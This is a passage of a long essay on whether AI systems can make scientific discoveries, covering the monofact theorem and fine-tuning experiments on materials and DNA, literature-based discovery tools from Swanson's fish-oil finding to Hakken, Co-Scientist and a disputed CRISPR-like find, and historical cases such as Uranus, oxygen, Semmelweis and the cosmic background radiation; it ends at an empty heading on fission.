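With the same numbers as before and β = 0.5, the allowance for sampling error is 0.035. The ceiling is 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.02 + 0.035), or about 0.13.

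For the floor, let ρ be the share of the model's unseen outputs that fall off the frontier. At least a fraction α of the others are true on average, so

D ≥ α · (1 − ρ) · (μ − c − sparsity term − sampling error)

The last bracket is the hallucination bound given earlier, which was 0.126 when the sparsity term was negligible. With α = 0.1 and ρ = 0.3, the lower bound on the discovery rate is 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.126, or about 0.009. On average, then, between 9 and 128 of every 1,000 outputs would be discoveries.

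This range is wide, and its ends depend on α and β, which Uzunoglu and colleagues acknowledge are hard to estimate in practice. The prediction that a higher monofact rate raises both ends is firmer. If everything else stays the same, raising the rate by 0.1 raises the ceiling by 0.05 and the floor by 0.007. Rare facts help, even though language models recall them badly, because a high monofact rate is a sign that the training data have not exhausted their source. If every fact in a large sample has turned up many times, the source probably has few new facts left.

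### Experiments with materials and DNA

To test the prediction, Uzunoglu and colleagues trained two open-weight models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's gemma-3-12b-it, on sets of examples with monofact rates from 0 to 1. Both models are small by the standards of late 2026, but anyone can retrain them.

In the materials task, the model had to name the exact formula of a material. The prompt gave the chemical elements, the type of material, its approximate stability and electronic properties, and its crystal structure with the atoms unlabelled. One training example listed iron, manganese, oxygen, phosphorus and antimony along with the positions of 36 atoms, and the answer was MnFe₃Sb₂(PO₄)₆. Because the prompt supplied the elements, the model only had to find the right proportions.

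The examples came from the Materials Project, a public database of materials and their computed properties. The team trained on the November 14, 2024 version and tested on formulas that first appeared in the September 25, 2025 version, after both models' original training data ended.

The models first trained on 10,000 examples to give formulas directly, then on another 4,000 that included written reasoning. The team gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 the correct formulas and had it write this reasoning. During testing, the models had to reason without the answer. The team scored them on a single attempt (pass@1) and on whether any of 16 attempts was correct (pass@16).

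Discovery rose with the monofact rate for both models, after both stages and under both ways of scoring. These are the pass@16 rates for gpt-oss-20b after the second stage, with and without the crystal structure in the prompt:

| Prompt | Monofact rate 0 | Monofact rate 0.5 | Monofact rate 1 | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With crystal structure | 21.3% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 6.5 points |
| Without crystal structure | 13.9% | 15.3% | 20.6% | 6.7 points |

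The gain is clear but modest. The model found 21.3% of the formulas after training on data with no monofacts, so more than three quarters of its success at the highest rate did not depend on them. Most of the gain came in the upper half of the range. With the structure in the prompt, the rise between rates of 0 and 0.5 is only slightly larger than its standard error.

The amount of information in the prompt made a bigger difference. At a monofact rate of 1, the model found 27.8% of the formulas with the full prompt and 13.9% when the prompt contained only the elements. When the team added Claude's whole line of reasoning, which Claude had written knowing the answer, the model found 97.3%.

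The second task came from regulatory genomics, the study of how DNA sequences control the activity of genes. The model received a sequence of 200 DNA letters and the changes in activity that an edit had caused in blood, liver and nerve cell lines. It had to identify the exact edit by giving its position, the new letters, and whether they replaced a letter or were inserted. There are 600 ways to replace a single letter in the sequence, not counting insertions. The team held out test examples at random because the whole dataset was newer than the models' original training data. Discovery again rose with the monofact rate in every setting.

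### Other explanations for the trend

Uzunoglu and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20b at low, medium and high reasoning effort. More effort produced more discoveries at every monofact rate, but discoveries still increased with the monofact rate. This suggests that too little reasoning doesn't fully explain why monofacts helped.

A training set with many monofacts also tends to be more diverse. To separate the two effects, the team built sets of 10,000 examples that each covered 5,000 chemical systems, where a chemical system is the set of elements in a material. Discovery still increased as the monofact rate rose from 0 to 0.4, so the number of systems can't be the whole explanation. But the sets also differed in how the examples were spread across systems. At a rate of 0, every system had two examples, while at 0.4, 4,000 systems had one each and the remaining 1,000 had six. Those groups of six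 related materials might teach a model how formulas vary within a system.

Because the floor subtracts the calibration error from the monofact rate, the theory predicts that the benefit of a higher monofact rate will weaken if calibration error grows with it. The team created this condition by training on the second-stage data for three or five passes instead of one. Discovery then stayed roughly flat as the monofact rate rose. The extra passes helped when there were few monofacts, but a single pass worked best when there were many.

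This result suggests that one method of reducing hallucination can also make a model miss discoveries. Miao and Kearns cut hallucination by up to 40% by deliberately repeating as little as 5% of the training examples, which made their models overconfident about those examples. In Kalai and Vempala's framework, this works by moving probability from unseen statements to seen ones. Unless that probability comes only from false statements, the model will lose some possible discoveries along with the errors.

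The benefit of monofacts carried over only partly between sciences. When gpt-oss-20b was trained on materials and genomics together, a higher monofact rate in the genomics data generally improved its results on materials, though not at every step. Models trained on genomics alone did much worse on materials, and their monofact rate made no difference. The models therefore did not learn a general ability to discover things from rare DNA sequences.

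#### How closely the experiments match the theorem

In the theorem, a monofact is a statement that occurs once, whereas the materials experiment counts chemical systems that occur once. Water and hydrogen peroxide both consist of hydrogen and oxygen, so a training set with just one example of each would have a monofact rate of zero, even though neither formula appears twice. The experiment also controlled only the data that the team added. Both models had already been trained on a great deal of chemistry, so a system that occurred once in the new data may have occurred many times in the earlier data.

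The test set raises a more serious difficulty, because the theorem assumes that the truths still to be found come from the same source as the training data. On the test materials, 98 to 99% of the model's output was unseen at every monofact rate, so the share of new formulas could hardly rise. A higher monofact rate instead changed how many of the new formulas were correct. Uzunoglu and colleagues attribute this to the test materials' different chemistry and accept that their prediction may not hold there. When they tested gpt-oss-20b on held-out materials from the 2024 version of the database, they found more unseen output, with more discoveries and more hallucinations, as the theorem predicts.

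The theorem does not explain the observed rise in discovery on later materials, which is the result that looks most like science. Perhaps training on many different chemical systems taught the models more general rules about which formulas are possible.

The later materials are also less new than their dates suggest. According to Materials Project's changelog, *Database Versions*, most of the structures added between the two versions came from GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that predicts stable crystals. The project added 15,483 GNoME structures in December 2024 and about 30,000 in April 2025. This agrees with a forum user's count of 45,608 in Materials Project (Ballmer, in *Number of materials in GNoME Explorer*), out of 381,000 in DeepMind's own collection. DeepMind had announced these predictions in November 2023, before either model's original training data ended, so many of the test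 formulas were probably public when the models were first trained.

That does not mean the models had memorised them. Before the additional training, the files describing the test materials were clearly harder for both models to predict than those describing the training materials. Memorised answers also would not explain why discovery rose with the monofact rate, since they would have been available at every rate, but they could have raised the overall level of success.

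### Which discoveries the theorem covers

The tests count an answer as a discovery only if it exactly matches the recorded one, a common measure that researchers also used in earlier attempts to predict materials from published abstracts. The measure is strict, since a different material that met all the requirements would count as a failure. But it is lenient in calling a match a discovery, because somebody had already chosen the problem, described it in useful terms and established that it had an answer.

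The theorem concerns how often a model's outputs are new truths, not how many new truths it can eventually find. A discovery rate of 0.9% would be poor for a system whose users believe everything it produces, but it could be excellent for one that makes a million proposals and has an easy, reliable way to check them. Das and Srivastava interpret hallucination as a consequence of innovation without feedback, and suggest that a model that learns from checks on its outputs might keep innovating while hallucinating less. The ceiling of 0.13 therefore does not limit a system that tests its guesses and learns from the results.

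The monofact rate also doesn't measure truths that the source of the data would never have produced. Butterflies caught in one valley help to estimate how many of that valley's species haven't been caught, but not what lives in the sea. Similarly, rare facts in the scientific literature can help to estimate how many facts of the kinds scientists already publish remain unseen, but not how many facts of other kinds they would publish under a new framework.

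Finally, the theorem fixes the set of possible statements in advance. If that set contains only chemical formulas or edits to DNA, every discovery is a new instance of a familiar kind. A set containing every text up to a certain length would be much larger and would include papers that introduce new concepts. But the theorem would still take as given which texts belong on the frontier, where the training data give them a reasonable chance of being true. The third step of the data-limit argument raises the question of whether a learner can build a concept that puts a new theory on the frontier, and the theorem does not answer it.

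## Searching existing literature and databases for discoveries nobody had made

The monofact theorem estimates how many of a model's guesses will be new and true, but not which ones. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, noticed that published papers, taken together, suggested fish oil might help people with Raynaud's disease, in which cold cuts off blood flow to the fingers. He could find no paper that proposed this. He called such findings "undiscovered public knowledge", and the search for them became a small field called literature-based discovery.

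### Fish oil and Raynaud's disease

*EpiphaNet*, which describes a later search tool, recounts the reasoning in steps:

1. Articles on Raynaud's disease (C) included a few reports that patients' blood was unusually viscous and their red blood cells unusually stiff.
2. These reports pointed to the literature on such properties of blood (B), where Swanson looked for titles that did not mention Raynaud's.
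3. Some of those articles showed that fish oil (A) makes blood less viscous and red cells more flexible.
4. Since A improves B, and B is abnormal in C, A might help with C.

*Two medical literatures that are logically but not bibliographically connected* (Swanson, 1987) compared 25 articles on what fish oil does to blood with 34 on how similar changes might help Raynaud's patients. Articles in each group cited virtually none in the other. Shared citations and index terms did not reveal the connection either, and Swanson had found it by trial and error.

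The A–B–C inference is weaker than a deduction. Viscous blood could be a result of Raynaud's disease rather than a cause, so thinning it might not help the fingers. Swanson and Smalheiser accept this in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (1996) and aim only to draw attention to a connection that may be worth investigating. The literature implicitly contained a reasonable hypothesis, but somebody still had to test it in a trial.

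Ralph DiGiacomo, Joel Kremer and Dhiraj Shah at Albany Medical College soon tested fish oil in 32 patients with Raynaud's. According to *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), they randomly assigned the patients to take 12 capsules a day of fish oil or olive oil, then timed how long the patients' fingers kept their blood flow in the cold. In the fish-oil group, the median time rose from 31.3 to 46.5 minutes after six weeks. The benefit appeared only in patients with primary Raynaud's, the form not caused by another disease.

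Swanson (1989), in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, presented the trial as support for his method. But the Albany team said they tested fish oil because it helps blood vessels respond to a shortage of blood, so they may have reached the idea without him. The medical benefit in this standard example of literature-based discovery was also still unproven after more than twenty years. *The efficacy of complementary and alternative medicine in the treatment of Raynaud's* (2009) reviewed 20 trials of various treatments, including three of essential fatty acids, and found no significant benefit from any of the nutritional supplements. Most of the trials were of poor quality, so the review does not rule out an effect.

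Swanson's second example, a link between magnesium deficiency and migraine, gained more support. In 1988 he found 11 indirect connections between the two. Swanson and Smalheiser report that by 1996, more than 12 research groups had found either a magnesium deficiency in migraine patients or an improvement when patients took magnesium.

#### Finding the right link among thousands

A thousand specialties form 499,500 pairs, and nobody can read the literature on all of them. Swanson and Smalheiser wrote a program called Arrowsmith to help find connections between subjects. It takes the titles of articles on two subjects, removes about 5,000 uninformative words, and lists the words that remain in both sets. An expert then decides which shared words indicate a real connection.

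In *Toward discovery support systems*, Gordon and Lindsay (1996) replicated the fish-oil discovery and developed computer searches to support such work. A fully automatic ranking in *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* did much worse. It scored everything indirectly connected to Raynaud's disease by the number of links shared with the disease, and fish oil came 1,025th. Magnesium came 166th for migraine. Some higher-ranked candidates may also be good ideas, but no laboratory could test a thousand for every disease.

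There is also some doubt about where Swanson got the hypothesis. *EpiphaNet* distinguishes open discovery, which starts from one subject and must find the other, from closed discovery, which starts with both and looks for what connects them. It treats open discovery as a form of abduction. But *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* notes that Swanson did not use open discovery in these examples. If he already had fish oil in mind, the search supplied only the argument for his hypothesis.

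### Predicting which materials researchers will study

Later systems ranked candidates without an expert to pick out the connecting words. In *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature*, Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues (2019) trained a program called Word2vec on about 3.3 million abstracts. Word2vec learns to predict which words appear near a given word, and in the process assigns each word a list of 200 numbers, called an embedding. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar embeddings.

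The method compares two embeddings u and v by the cosine of the angle between them:

cos θ = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Suppose for simplicity that each embedding had two numbers, counting how often a word appears near "band gap" and near "chalcogenide" (a class of compounds containing sulphur, selenium or tellurium). If "thermoelectric" has the counts (3, 4) and some material has (4, 3), the cosine is (12 + 12)/(5 × 5) = 0.96, close to the maximum of 1. The two words get a high similarity score even if they have never appeared in the same abstract. This is Swanson's inference with many B terms, each adding a little to the score.

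A thermoelectric material turns heat into electricity. Tshitoyan and colleagues ranked materials by how close their embeddings were to that of "thermoelectric". Their predictions were the highest-ranked materials that nobody had yet studied as thermoelectrics. To test this method, they trained a separate model on each of 18 sets of abstracts, with cutoffs from 2001 to 2018, and checked what researchers published afterwards. Compared with a randomly chosen unstudied material, one of a model's top 50 predictions was on average eight times as likely to be studied as a thermoelectric within five years. It was three times as likely as a random material with a band gap, which most good thermoelectrics have.

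Using only abstracts from before 2009, the model ranked CuGaTe₂ in its top five, four years before researchers reported it as a thermoelectric. It became one of the best-known thermoelectrics. Two others of the five appeared in the literature about eight or nine years after the prediction. Nobody had studied the remaining two by 2019, perhaps because they contain toxic or expensive elements.

These figures measure what scientists chose to study, which depends only partly on what works. Sourati and Evans (2023), in *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*, used this difference by modelling the scientists as well as the science. Their program takes random walks through the literature. It starts with a property such as ferroelectricity, picks a paper that mentions it, picks a material or an author from that paper, then picks another paper that involves the same material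 or author, and so on. A step to a co-author represents a conversation, and a step to a material represents reading. If the walks often reach a material, somebody interested in the property is likely to think of it.

Using a 2001 cutoff and tested on later papers up to 2018, this method was on average about twice as precise as the Word2vec approach for three properties of energy materials. At predicting new uses for existing drugs, it was 43% more precise than the same kind of model without author information. For COVID-19, 38% of its predicted treatments entered a clinical trial within a year, compared with 10% for predictions from text alone. Entering a trial doesn't show that a treatment works, though, and in the panic of 2020 it may have depended heavily on researchers' personal connections.

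Information about authors explains only part of the gain in materials. When Sourati and Evans removed authors from the walks, the method still clearly beat Word2vec, probably because it ignored the vague words in abstracts that add noise. Even so, the result changes how one should interpret a successful back-test, in which a model predicts events after a past cutoff. The model may do well because it has learned something about nature or just the habits of a research community.

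Tshitoyan and colleagues made one check that did not depend on those habits. They looked up the calculated power factor, a measure of thermoelectric performance, for their top ten untested predictions. The average was 40.8 microwatts per square kelvin per centimetre, compared with 11.5 for all the unstudied candidates and about 17 for known thermoelectrics. The abstracts therefore contained information about how untested materials would perform.

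Sourati and Evans also used their method in reverse, to look for promising connections that scientists were unlikely to make because no researcher's work linked the two subjects. Swanson's two literatures were one such pair. If existing expertise shapes which discoveries people make, some good ones can go unmade for a long time because nobody with the right expertise has read the relevant work.

### How far ahead the literature can predict

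The most extensive recent test comes from Sony AI. *Hakken* (Besold, Akujuobi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that represents biomedical knowledge as a graph of facts, each with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "mefloquine prevents malaria". The graph has 254,806 subjects and objects, 23 types of relation and about 7.1 million facts. The subjects and objects can form over 32 billion pairs, most of them unexamined.

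For each pair, one part of Hakken tracks how the surrounding graph has changed over the years, while another part, a language model, processes sentences that mention only one member of the pair. Together, the two parts estimate which relations hold.

To see how far ahead the system could predict, Besold and colleagues gave it facts up to a cutoff and divided the next ten years into two-year windows. For each window, recall is the share of newly published relations that the system had predicted. If 1,000 relations first appeared in 2003 and 2004 and the system had predicted 600 of them from facts up to 2000, recall for that window would be 60%. The test does not measure how many predictions were wrong, because a predicted relation that nobody has published may be false or may not have been checked yet.

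A system could get perfect recall by predicting everything. To allow for this, the team shuffled Hakken's scores within each type of relation, which kept the distribution of scores but removed any information about individual pairs. The shuffled scores gave a recall of about 0.24 in the early windows, substantially below Hakken's. Averaged over types of relation, Hakken's recall declined by 8% over the ten years. The decline was nearly the same for cutoffs of 1990, 2000 and 2010.

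Besold and colleagues conclude that the literature contains lasting constraints that make many discoveries predictable. If they are right, biology did not run out of unstated connections as it grew, and connections published ten years later were only slightly harder to predict than those published within two years.

Leakage makes this conclusion less secure. The language model is a version of Mistral-7B released in May 2024, so its training data may have included many of the papers that Hakken was supposed to predict with a cutoff of 1990. Besold and colleagues consider leakage very unlikely because they supplied only sentences from before the cutoff, but the model could still use what it learned in its original training. Their earlier system used the graph without a language model. With a cutoff of 2020, it recalled 46% of later relations, averaged over types, compared with 61% for the new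 system and 7% for random guessing. Most of the predictive power therefore does not need the language model, though the extra 15 points might come partly from leakage. A language model trained only on text from before the cutoff would remove the doubt.

Hakken also produced new results. It generated about 1.5 million hypotheses about genes related to ageing. A selection process and a group of biologists chose three to test in the laboratory. An independent company found evidence that the gene TP53 affects the activity of BAMBI and that the enzyme RAF1 affects TNF, but found none for the third hypothesis. The direction of the RAF1 effect is unclear. Hakken had predicted that RAF1 reduces TNF, and cells treated with a RAF1 inhibitor did produce more TNF, but they also showed signs that the drug had activated RAF1 instead of blocking it. We can infer little about the remaining hypotheses from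 these three, which were not a random sample. Even if they had been, two successes out of three would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 10% to 99%.

#### Predicting questions

Scientists also have to decide what to ask. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026) tested whether programs could use astronomy papers published before a cutoff date to pose questions that later papers would take up. When a language model wrote the questions directly, later papers engaged with 96% of them but answered only 15%. When a program first built the questions from the structure of the evidence in earlier papers, later papers answered 39%. In 13% of cases they did so by refuting an assumption behind the question, which never happened with the language model's own questions.

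The language model's questions seem to have covered topics astronomers would care about without identifying where a particular result was vulnerable. They were answered no more often than questions filled in from random templates. The exact percentages are not very reliable, because two people who independently judged the outcomes agreed barely more than they would by chance (0.17 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But Mao found that the comparisons between methods held up under three different judges.

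### Facts scattered through training data

All of these systems search for connections on purpose, but a language model might also make connections during training without being asked to. Johannes Treutlein, Dami Choi and colleagues tested this in *Connecting the Dots* (2024). They took OpenAI's GPT-3.5, already trained on ordinary text, and trained it further only on distances between known cities and an unnamed one, "City 50337". No single example revealed which city it was.

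Anyone with a map can work out the answer from the distances. The distance to one known city places City 50337 on a circle, the distance to a second narrows it to two points at most, and the distance to a third usually shows which point is right. After training, the team asked the model what City 50337 was, which country it was in and what people ate there, without showing it the distances again. The model often correctly identified the city as Paris and gave matching answers about the country and food.

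In other tasks, models trained only on the results of single coin flips could report whether a coin was biased. Models trained on pairs of numbers, x and f(x), could write down simple rules such as x + 14 and compute their inverses. Putting the same examples in the prompt instead of training on them worked substantially worse.

The ability was unreliable. GPT-3.5 failed to learn some of the functions. GPT-4 did better on the tasks the team gave both models, but the team did not test it on the functions. In general, the models were much better at predicting further examples than at stating the rule. In an informal follow-up, a model that had learned f(x) = 1.75x was right on 82% of inputs outside its training range, but the definitions it gave included 1.5x, 2x and 3.5x. Across models and functions, the correlation between predicting well on such inputs and defining the function correctly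 was only about 0.16. A model may therefore use a pattern latent in its data but be unable to describe it to a scientist.

Atticus Wang and colleagues reproduced several results of this kind in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025). They found that in many of them, the additional training in effect added one fixed set of numbers to the model's internal state, which pushed the model towards a concept it already had. On this explanation, the distances connected the label "City 50337" to what the model already knew about Paris, rather than teaching it about a new place.

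### Two contested discoveries

#### Co-Scientist and the borrowed tails

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng et al., 2025) describes a Google system in which several AI agents propose, debate and rank hypotheses. The system's best-known test concerned a puzzle about how genes move between bacteria.

Phages are viruses that infect bacteria. A typical phage has a shell that holds its DNA and a tail that attaches to particular kinds of bacteria. Some stretches of bacterial DNA, called cf-PICIs, spread by making their own shells and taking tails from phages. Biologists had found the same cf-PICIs in very different species, which was odd because most phages infect only a narrow range of hosts. José Penadés and Tiago Costa of Imperial College London had explained this in experiments they had not yet published, which showed that the shells can take tails from phages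 that infect other species. The tail determines which bacteria the cf-PICI can enter.

The researchers gave Co-Scientist a short description of the puzzle. Two days later, its top-ranked hypothesis matched their unpublished answer. Penadés was surprised enough to ask Google whether the system had access to his computer, and Google said it did not. He and Costa co-authored Google's paper, so this was not an independent evaluation.

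The system did have an important clue, a 2023 paper in which Penadés's own group described how cf-PICIs take phage tails in order to spread. *New Scientist* reported in March 2025 that this paper was in the material the system received. Penadés told the magazine that everything needed for the answer had already been published, but in separate pieces. The system still had to infer that cf-PICIs take tails from the phages of other species.

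That step was small but had delayed the experts. In 2023 the group thought that the shells could take tails only from phages in the same cell, and they later found that shells could also pick up tails outside it. Co-Scientist may have reached the answer because it overlooked the assumption that had misled the researchers. The fourth step of the data-limit argument holds that training inclines a learner towards the received view, but here a system trained on the literature proposed something that the specialists' view had ruled out. This is a single case, though, and overlooking assumptions will more often lead to a wrong answer than a right one.

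#### An enzyme system in DNA databases

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 agents running its model Claude had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR. Nobody had necessarily interpreted the DNA sequences they searched, so parts of the finding need not have already appeared in published papers.

In October, CNN's "Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy" reported that researchers in Copenhagen had already been working on the system. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic had told The New York Times in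 September that it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot read them ("Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?").

The dispute is about who deserves credit and how much the agents did alone, not whether the databases contained the answer. If the two groups worked independently, the fact that both found the same system in publicly available sequences is good evidence that the databases contained it. If people steered the agents towards it, the databases still held the enzymes, but the case provides much less evidence about whether an AI system can find such enzymes without knowing where to look.

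### Whether any search produced a new concept

These discoveries added to knowledge, but all of them relate things that already had names. Swanson connected fish oil, Raynaud's disease and blood viscosity, and other work connected CuGaTe₂ with thermoelectricity, TP53 with BAMBI, and phage tails with the shells that pick them up. Where a language model helped make the connection, the discovery counts against Wolf's complaint in 2025 that language models had produced nothing new by connecting facts that nobody had related.

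The CRISPR-like system is the most likely exception, because biologists may need a new concept to explain what it does. But as of early October, its function was unknown. The agents had found something that needed explaining, and the comparison with CRISPR relied on a concept biologists already had.

Tshitoyan and colleagues' embeddings come closer to building a concept. When the team plotted the embeddings of the chemical elements in two dimensions, the layout reflected the periodic table, although the program, Word2vec, had only the text of scientific abstracts to learn from. But the chemists who wrote those abstracts knew the periodic table and chose their words accordingly. Word2vec may therefore have recovered their concept without being able to form it from the behaviour of the elements alone.

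*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026), a survey by the builder of two early robot scientists, calls inventing concepts that a machine's designers did not specify an unresolved challenge. The literature searches provide little evidence about whether machines can do this, because almost none of the searches could have introduced a new concept. Hakken's graph has the same subjects and objects at every date, and only the relations between them change. Word2vec can rank only words that occur in its abstracts. If the most useful biomedical idea of the 1990s had required a term that did not exist in 1990, Hakken could not have proposed it, and its recall would not have fallen as a result.

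## Observations that waited for a concept: cases from the history of science

Scientists have often recorded something important years before anyone understood it. The delay can come from a missing concept, a poor instrument, a calculation nobody has done, or colleagues who ignore the right answer. A delay alone therefore doesn't show that data are useless until somebody supplies the right concept. The five cases below combine these causes in different ways.

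### Uranus

On 13 March 1781 William Herschel noticed an unfamiliar object through his telescope, and astronomers soon worked out that it was a planet beyond Saturn. According to Forbes in *The Pre-Discovery Observations of Uranus*, astronomers had already recorded Uranus as a star at least 22 times between 1690 and 1771. John Flamsteed's catalogue included it as 34 Tauri, and Tobias Mayer's as star number 964. Pierre Charles Le Monnier recorded it a dozen times.

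These astronomers already had the concept of a planet, since people had identified planets by their motion against the stars since antiquity. They had just not compared Uranus's positions on different nights. Le Monnier was cataloguing stars as reference points for tracking the moon, so he had no need to. Even a comparison might not have revealed the motion, because Uranus takes 84 years to go round the sun and moves on average about 2 arcminutes in three days, a fifteenth of the moon's width. Le Monnier often mistimed stars by several seconds, and a 4-second error shifts a star's position by up to 1 arcminute. He was also unlucky to see Uranus near a point where it appears to stand still, according to Motherboard's *How this unlucky irritable disorganized astronomer was thwarted by Uranus*.

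Once astronomers knew roughly how Uranus moved, Johann Bode calculated where it had been in 1756 and found a likely match in Mayer's star 964, which was missing from its recorded place. The planet was therefore already in the old catalogues, and someone who checked them against the sky before 1781 could have noticed the missing star. But some stars are missing only because the catalogue is wrong. Bode had first suspected that a missing star Tycho Brahe recorded in 1589 was the planet, but later calculations made him give up that idea. Herschel had a better clue because his telescope showed the planet as a disc, while stars look like points.

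### Oxygen

In 1774 Joseph Priestley heated red mercury oxide and collected a gas in which candles burned unusually well. Thomas Kuhn recounts in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that Priestley first took the gas for nitrous oxide and then, in 1775, for ordinary air with less phlogiston than usual. Chemists thought that burning things released a substance called phlogiston and that air containing little of it could absorb more, which would explain why candles burned so well in the gas.

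However, the phlogiston theory had trouble explaining changes in weight. Heating 216.6 grams of mercury oxide produces 200.6 grams of mercury and 16 grams of gas. According to the theory, the oxide was mercury that had lost its phlogiston, so the mercury had to become 16 grams lighter while regaining phlogiston. Antoine Lavoisier instead held that the oxide was mercury combined with a gas, and that burning things took this gas from the air.

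Lavoisier could find the parts of his concept of oxygen in print. Chemists had known for more than a century that metals gain weight when they turn into what we now call oxides, and Joseph Black had shown in 1756 that a solid can hold a gas and release it when heated. Priestley already knew every word in the phrase "the part of the air that combines with things when they burn." A learner restricted to the chemical literature of 1774 could therefore have expressed the new concept, but it would have had to abandon phlogiston theory, which explained a great deal. Priestley held to that theory until he died in 1804. Lavoisier's concept was partly wrong too, because he thought that all acids contained oxygen.

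### Childbed fever

In the 1840s the Vienna maternity hospital had one clinic for training doctors and another for training midwives, and admitted women to them on alternate days. *Semmelweis. His Life and his Doctrine* (Sinclair, 1909) reports that 459 of 4,010 women (11.4%) died in the doctors' clinic in 1846, compared with 105 of 3,754 (2.8%) in the midwives' clinic. Most of the deaths were from childbed fever, an infection that follows birth.

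Ignaz Semmelweis, an assistant physician in the doctors' clinic, considered and rejected many explanations, including overcrowding and fear of the priest who brought the last rites. In March 1847 his colleague Jakob Kolletschka died after a student's scalpel cut him during an autopsy, and his body showed the same damage as the women's. Semmelweis concluded that doctors and students were carrying "cadaverous particles" from the autopsy room to the ward. In mid-May he began making them wash their hands in a chlorine solution.

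Stang, Standl and Poole (2022), in *A twenty-first century perspective on concepts of modern epidemiology*, recalculated the death rates from his records:

| Period, doctors' clinic | Deaths / women admitted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| July 1840 – October 1846 | 2,117 / 18,793 | 11.3% |
| November 1846 – March 1847 | 75 / 1,523 | 4.9% |
| April 1847 | 57 / 312 | 18.3% |
| May 1847 (washing begins) | 36 / 294 | 12.2% |
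| June 1847 – February 1849 | 122 / 6,189 | 2.0% |

The rate had already fallen once before anyone began washing their hands. Semmelweis attributed that fall to a change of staff, since the physician who replaced him that winter rarely did autopsies.

Semmelweis had no germ theory, but one was already in print. An April 1840 review of Jakob Henle's *Pathological Investigations* describes Henle's argument that living parasites cause contagious diseases, including "one kind of puerperal fever" (childbed fever). Henle relied partly on a silkworm disease in which a fungus visibly passed from worm to worm. The reviewer thought the case strong but noted that nobody had seen such parasites causing contagion in people or other higher animals. Doctors had looked at microbes through microscopes since the seventeenth century, but they thought diseases produced the microbes.

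Semmelweis could save lives without Henle's theory or a microscope, but he needed his colleagues to believe him, and most did not. *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis* (Lynøe, Juth and Eriksson, 2025) attributes their disbelief partly to the first published results, which compared a death rate of 5.6% in the first five months of 1847 with 3.0% in the last seven. Johann Klein, who ran the clinic, attributed the drop to natural variation. The 5.6% figure was probably wrong, because the records give 912 births for February when 312 is far more likely. With that correction, the rate is 7.8%.

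One infected patient could endanger a whole ward, so the women's risks were not independent, and the monthly rate in 1841 had ranged from 0.7% to 22.6%. Klein's objection was therefore reasonable at first, although even the uncorrected drop is about four times its standard error if the risks are treated as independent. The objection became much weaker in 1848, when both clinics had a rate of 1.3%, but Semmelweis did not publish those figures himself until his 1861 book.

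Some readers accepted Semmelweis's evidence earlier. *Prophylaxis of Epidemic of Puerperal Fever*, a journal notice of 1852, called it "overwhelming testimony". But the James Lind Library's *Ignaz Phillip Semmelweis studies of death in childbirth* concludes that his work had very little effect on obstetric practice. Maternity hospitals began using antiseptics routinely only in the 1880s, when they copied Joseph Lister's methods from surgery. By then, bacteriologists had shown that microbes cause disease.

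### A temperature in interstellar space

In 1941 the Canadian astronomer Andrew McKellar estimated the temperature of molecules between the stars. Molecules of cyanogen (CN) absorb slightly different wavelengths of starlight depending on whether they are rotating. From the strengths of the absorption lines, McKellar worked out what share of the molecules was rotating, which depends on the temperature T in kelvins, or degrees above absolute zero:

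n₁/n₀ = 3 · e^(−5.45/T)

Here n₀ is the number of molecules that are not rotating and n₁ is the number in the slowest state of rotation. McKellar calculated T = 2.3 K, which corresponds to 28 rotating molecules for every 100 at rest. Starlight alone could not have set so many rotating. According to the British radio observatory Jodrell Bank, starlight has a temperature of only about 0.00000001 K at the wavelength that makes cyanogen rotate.

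Physicists now attribute the rotation to the cosmic background radiation, which is left over from the hot early universe and has a temperature of 2.7 K. Nobody had predicted this radiation by 1941. Several of the ideas needed to predict it were already known, including the expansion of the universe and Richard Tolman's proof from the 1930s that thermal radiation cools as space expands. But physicists had little reason to assume the universe began hot until George Gamow's group tried to explain the origin of the chemical elements. In 1948 two of its members, Ralph Alpher and Robert Herman, predicted leftover radiation at about 5 K.

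From then on, both the observation and the concept were in print, as with Swanson's papers on fish oil and Raynaud's disease. In 1950, Gerhard Herzberg quoted McKellar's temperature in a standard textbook, adding that it had only "a very restricted meaning". Fred Hoyle did connect it with Gamow's theory, but he wrongly told Gamow that 2.3 K was too cold for the theory to be right. Gamow's group was then estimating between 6 and 50 K. Lewis (2021) found in *Cold Case* that Hoyle also remembered discussing the result with Robert Dicke, whose Princeton group later set out to look for the radiation. Hoyle recalled these conversations decades later, but his recollections suggest that cosmologists knew of the measurement and misjudged it.

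Arthur Eddington had calculated that all the starlight in space carries as much energy as thermal radiation at about 3 K. Walter Adams, who had photographed the cyanogen lines, thought this explained the result. He overlooked that hardly any of the starlight's energy is at the wavelength cyanogen absorbs, so the match was a coincidence.

Radio astronomers may then have detected the radiation several times without noticing. Émile Le Roux measured 3 ± 2 K in 1955, and Tigran Shmaonov measured 4 ± 3 K in 1957. Combining the two gives about 3.3 ± 1.7 K, which is too uncertain to have convinced anybody. In 1965 Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson of Bell Laboratories had a much better instrument, which they calibrated against liquid helium. It showed a definite excess that they had spent a year trying to remove. They learned what the excess was only when they heard about the Princeton group's prediction.

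### Fission

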